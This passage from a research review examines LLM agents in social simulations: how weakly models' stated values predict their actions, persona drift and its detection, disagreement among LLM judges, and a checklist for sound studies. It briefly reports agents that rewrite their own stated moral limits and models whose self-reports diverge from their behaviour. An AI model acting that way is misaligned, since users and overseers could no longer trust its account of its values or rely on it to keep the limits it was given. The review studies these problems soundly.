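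A model's answers about its broad traits predicted almost nothing about its behaviour. When the questions and the behaviour were in the same conversation, its answers about the specific behaviour had an average correlation of 0.40 with what it did, about the same as in people. This average excludes stereotypes, where the correlation was negative. In separate conversations, the correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07 for yielding to others and from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty. Only two of the 11 models still showed a clear relationship overall. Separate conversations are the more relevant test because an agent usually negotiates in a different conversation from the one where a researcher checked its values.

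Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models 30 personas. The personas generally made a model's answers more consistent between conversations, but they didn't create a link between answers and actions in any model that had lacked one.

Two other studies examined values directly. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), the rate at which actions matched stated values was mostly below 0.25 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and reached 0.65 at best, but those models are now old. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared answers to a Schwartz questionnaire with choices in concrete scenarios and found only a modest match in both people and models, so a simulated person who always acted on their stated values would also be unrealistic. The models also did worse at adopting a value as a persona than at identifying it.

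Personas can still change actions a great deal, as the power persona did in the village. That persona explicitly mentioned control over resources, so it worked more like a specific instruction than a broad trait.

A persona may outweigh payoffs that an agent can see. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026), an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen each made one choice about the environment. In 12 of the 53 scenarios, the payoffs favoured polluting, not regulating, not campaigning and buying cheap products. Groups with personas almost never reached this outcome, even when they could see all the payoffs. When agents had no personas but could see the payoffs, the two Qwen models reached it in 65 to 90% of runs, while the Llama and Mistral models still did not.

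Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that the choice of persona determines the outcome of a simulation. But this outcome requires all four agents to go along, so one activist who campaigns regardless is enough to prevent it. That agent could be faithfully portraying an activist whose convictions the payoff table leaves out. When the persona and the payoff table conflict, the experiment partly measures which of them the model follows.

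Personas can also fade. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites evidence that models start to drift from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation and eventually return to their default behaviour. In a negotiation between two copies of one model, this return to a shared default would look like two opponents finding common ground.

*SPASM* (2026) describes a way to detect such drift. Researchers ask an agent about its motives before the interaction and again at fixed turns. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the drift at turn t is

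1 − cos(eₜ, e₀),

where e₀ stands for the first answer and eₜ for the later one. The result is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction. This again measures words, so the researcher should also repeat a small choice, such as a trade-off between price and date. It is safer to question a copy of the agent that then leaves the simulation, because Kocielnik and colleagues found that questions in the same conversation can change what a model does next.

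An agent might also change its values openly. The 25 agents in *MicroVerse* (2026), whose survival depends on access to water, can rewrite their own stated values and moral limits, and the software records those values and limits at fixed intervals. People sometimes change their minds during a dispute, so some revision may be realistic in a simulation of people, but that does not justify an agent that acts for a user dropping the user's moral limits.

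### Judges, repeated runs and cost

LLM judges can give very different verdicts on the same material. For *The PIMMUR Principles*, six models judged whether each simulation's instructions steered agents towards the expected result. GPT-5.6 Terra found no such steering in 28% of the simulations, and Gemini 3.7 Flash found none in 73%. On 33 simulations that people had also judged, the models' agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.24 for Gemini to 0.61 for the best two models. The models often treated an assigned personality as improper steering, whereas people saw it as a normal way to make agents differ.

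A fixed rule avoids this problem but can make its own errors. When Andric's software could not read a move, it recorded the move as opposition, which could make agreement look rarer than it was. Andric therefore recounted the results, treating every such move as a concession. In the main comparison, the recount changed the results of at most three of the 15 runs in any condition, so unreadable moves could not explain the lack of agreement.

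Results can also vary between batches of the same experiment. In the study of the two servers, 26% to 45% of Haiku agents and 27% to 52% of Luna agents chose server A before hearing that it worked, depending on the batch. In the batch where both percentages were highest, hearing that server A worked had no clear effect on the number of finished jobs.

Most of the village experiments had only three runs per condition. Even if all three runs end the same way, the lower 95% Wilson bound on how often that outcome occurs is 0.44, so it might occur less than half the time. Adding agents to each village would not solve this, because agents in the same village influence each other and so are not independent observations.

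Running a simulation more times takes more compute, especially when agents talk. To limit compute, the PIMMUR researchers rebuilt one simulation with 300 agents instead of the original 2,500. Simulating groups from a model's measured choice probabilities, as Flint and colleagues did for the naming game, takes less compute. In the server study, such predictions differed from the observed averages by only 0.06 jobs on average in the 34 conditions where choices varied. But each agent there made one choice from a short list without seeing what the others did. A negotiation in ordinary language has far too many possible situations to measure the choice probabilities in each one.

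### Checks for a sound study

*The PIMMUR Principles* sets six conditions for simulations that claim to represent people. The agents should differ from one another, interact and remember what happened. The instructions should not dictate the result or reveal the purpose of the experiment, and the researchers should compare the outcome with human data. Only 14 of the 576 simulations met all six. Among those with enough information to tell, 15% of negotiation studies and 8% of studies on norms and sanctions compared their results with human data.

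These conditions do not deal with opposed values in particular. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether disputes over values end worse than disputes over money, and simulates siblings who are planning their father's funeral. A sound study would include the following checks:

1. The issues and their weights stay the same in both versions, and only the siblings' reasons change. A third version gives the siblings identical wishes, to show how often the agents fail when they have nothing to argue about.
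2. Scripted agents play first. If programs that concede gradually cannot agree either, the rules are probably at fault.
3. Each agent makes some private choices before and after the talks, in separate conversations. If the religious sibling's agent will now trade away the prayers for a cheaper venue, the researcher needs to know whether it was persuaded or lost its persona.
4. The researcher asks the models what the experiment is testing, and repeats it with an unfamiliar story and without points.
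5. Every pair of models plays both ways round, so that neither side of the dispute always has the better negotiator.
6. The report gives the full range of endings, with margins of error based on the number of negotiations. Thirty identical endings would give a Wilson bound of 0.89. The researcher repeats at least one condition in a later batch.
7. Agreement requires a formal offer that both agents accept. If an LLM judge has to rate anything else, people rate a random sample too, and the researcher reports how often they agree with the judge.
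8. Pairs of people who hold the two views negotiate the same case. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) suggests training a classifier to tell simulated interactions from human ones. If it scores close to 0.5 on a standard measure called the area under the curve, it is only guessing, and the simulation has passed.
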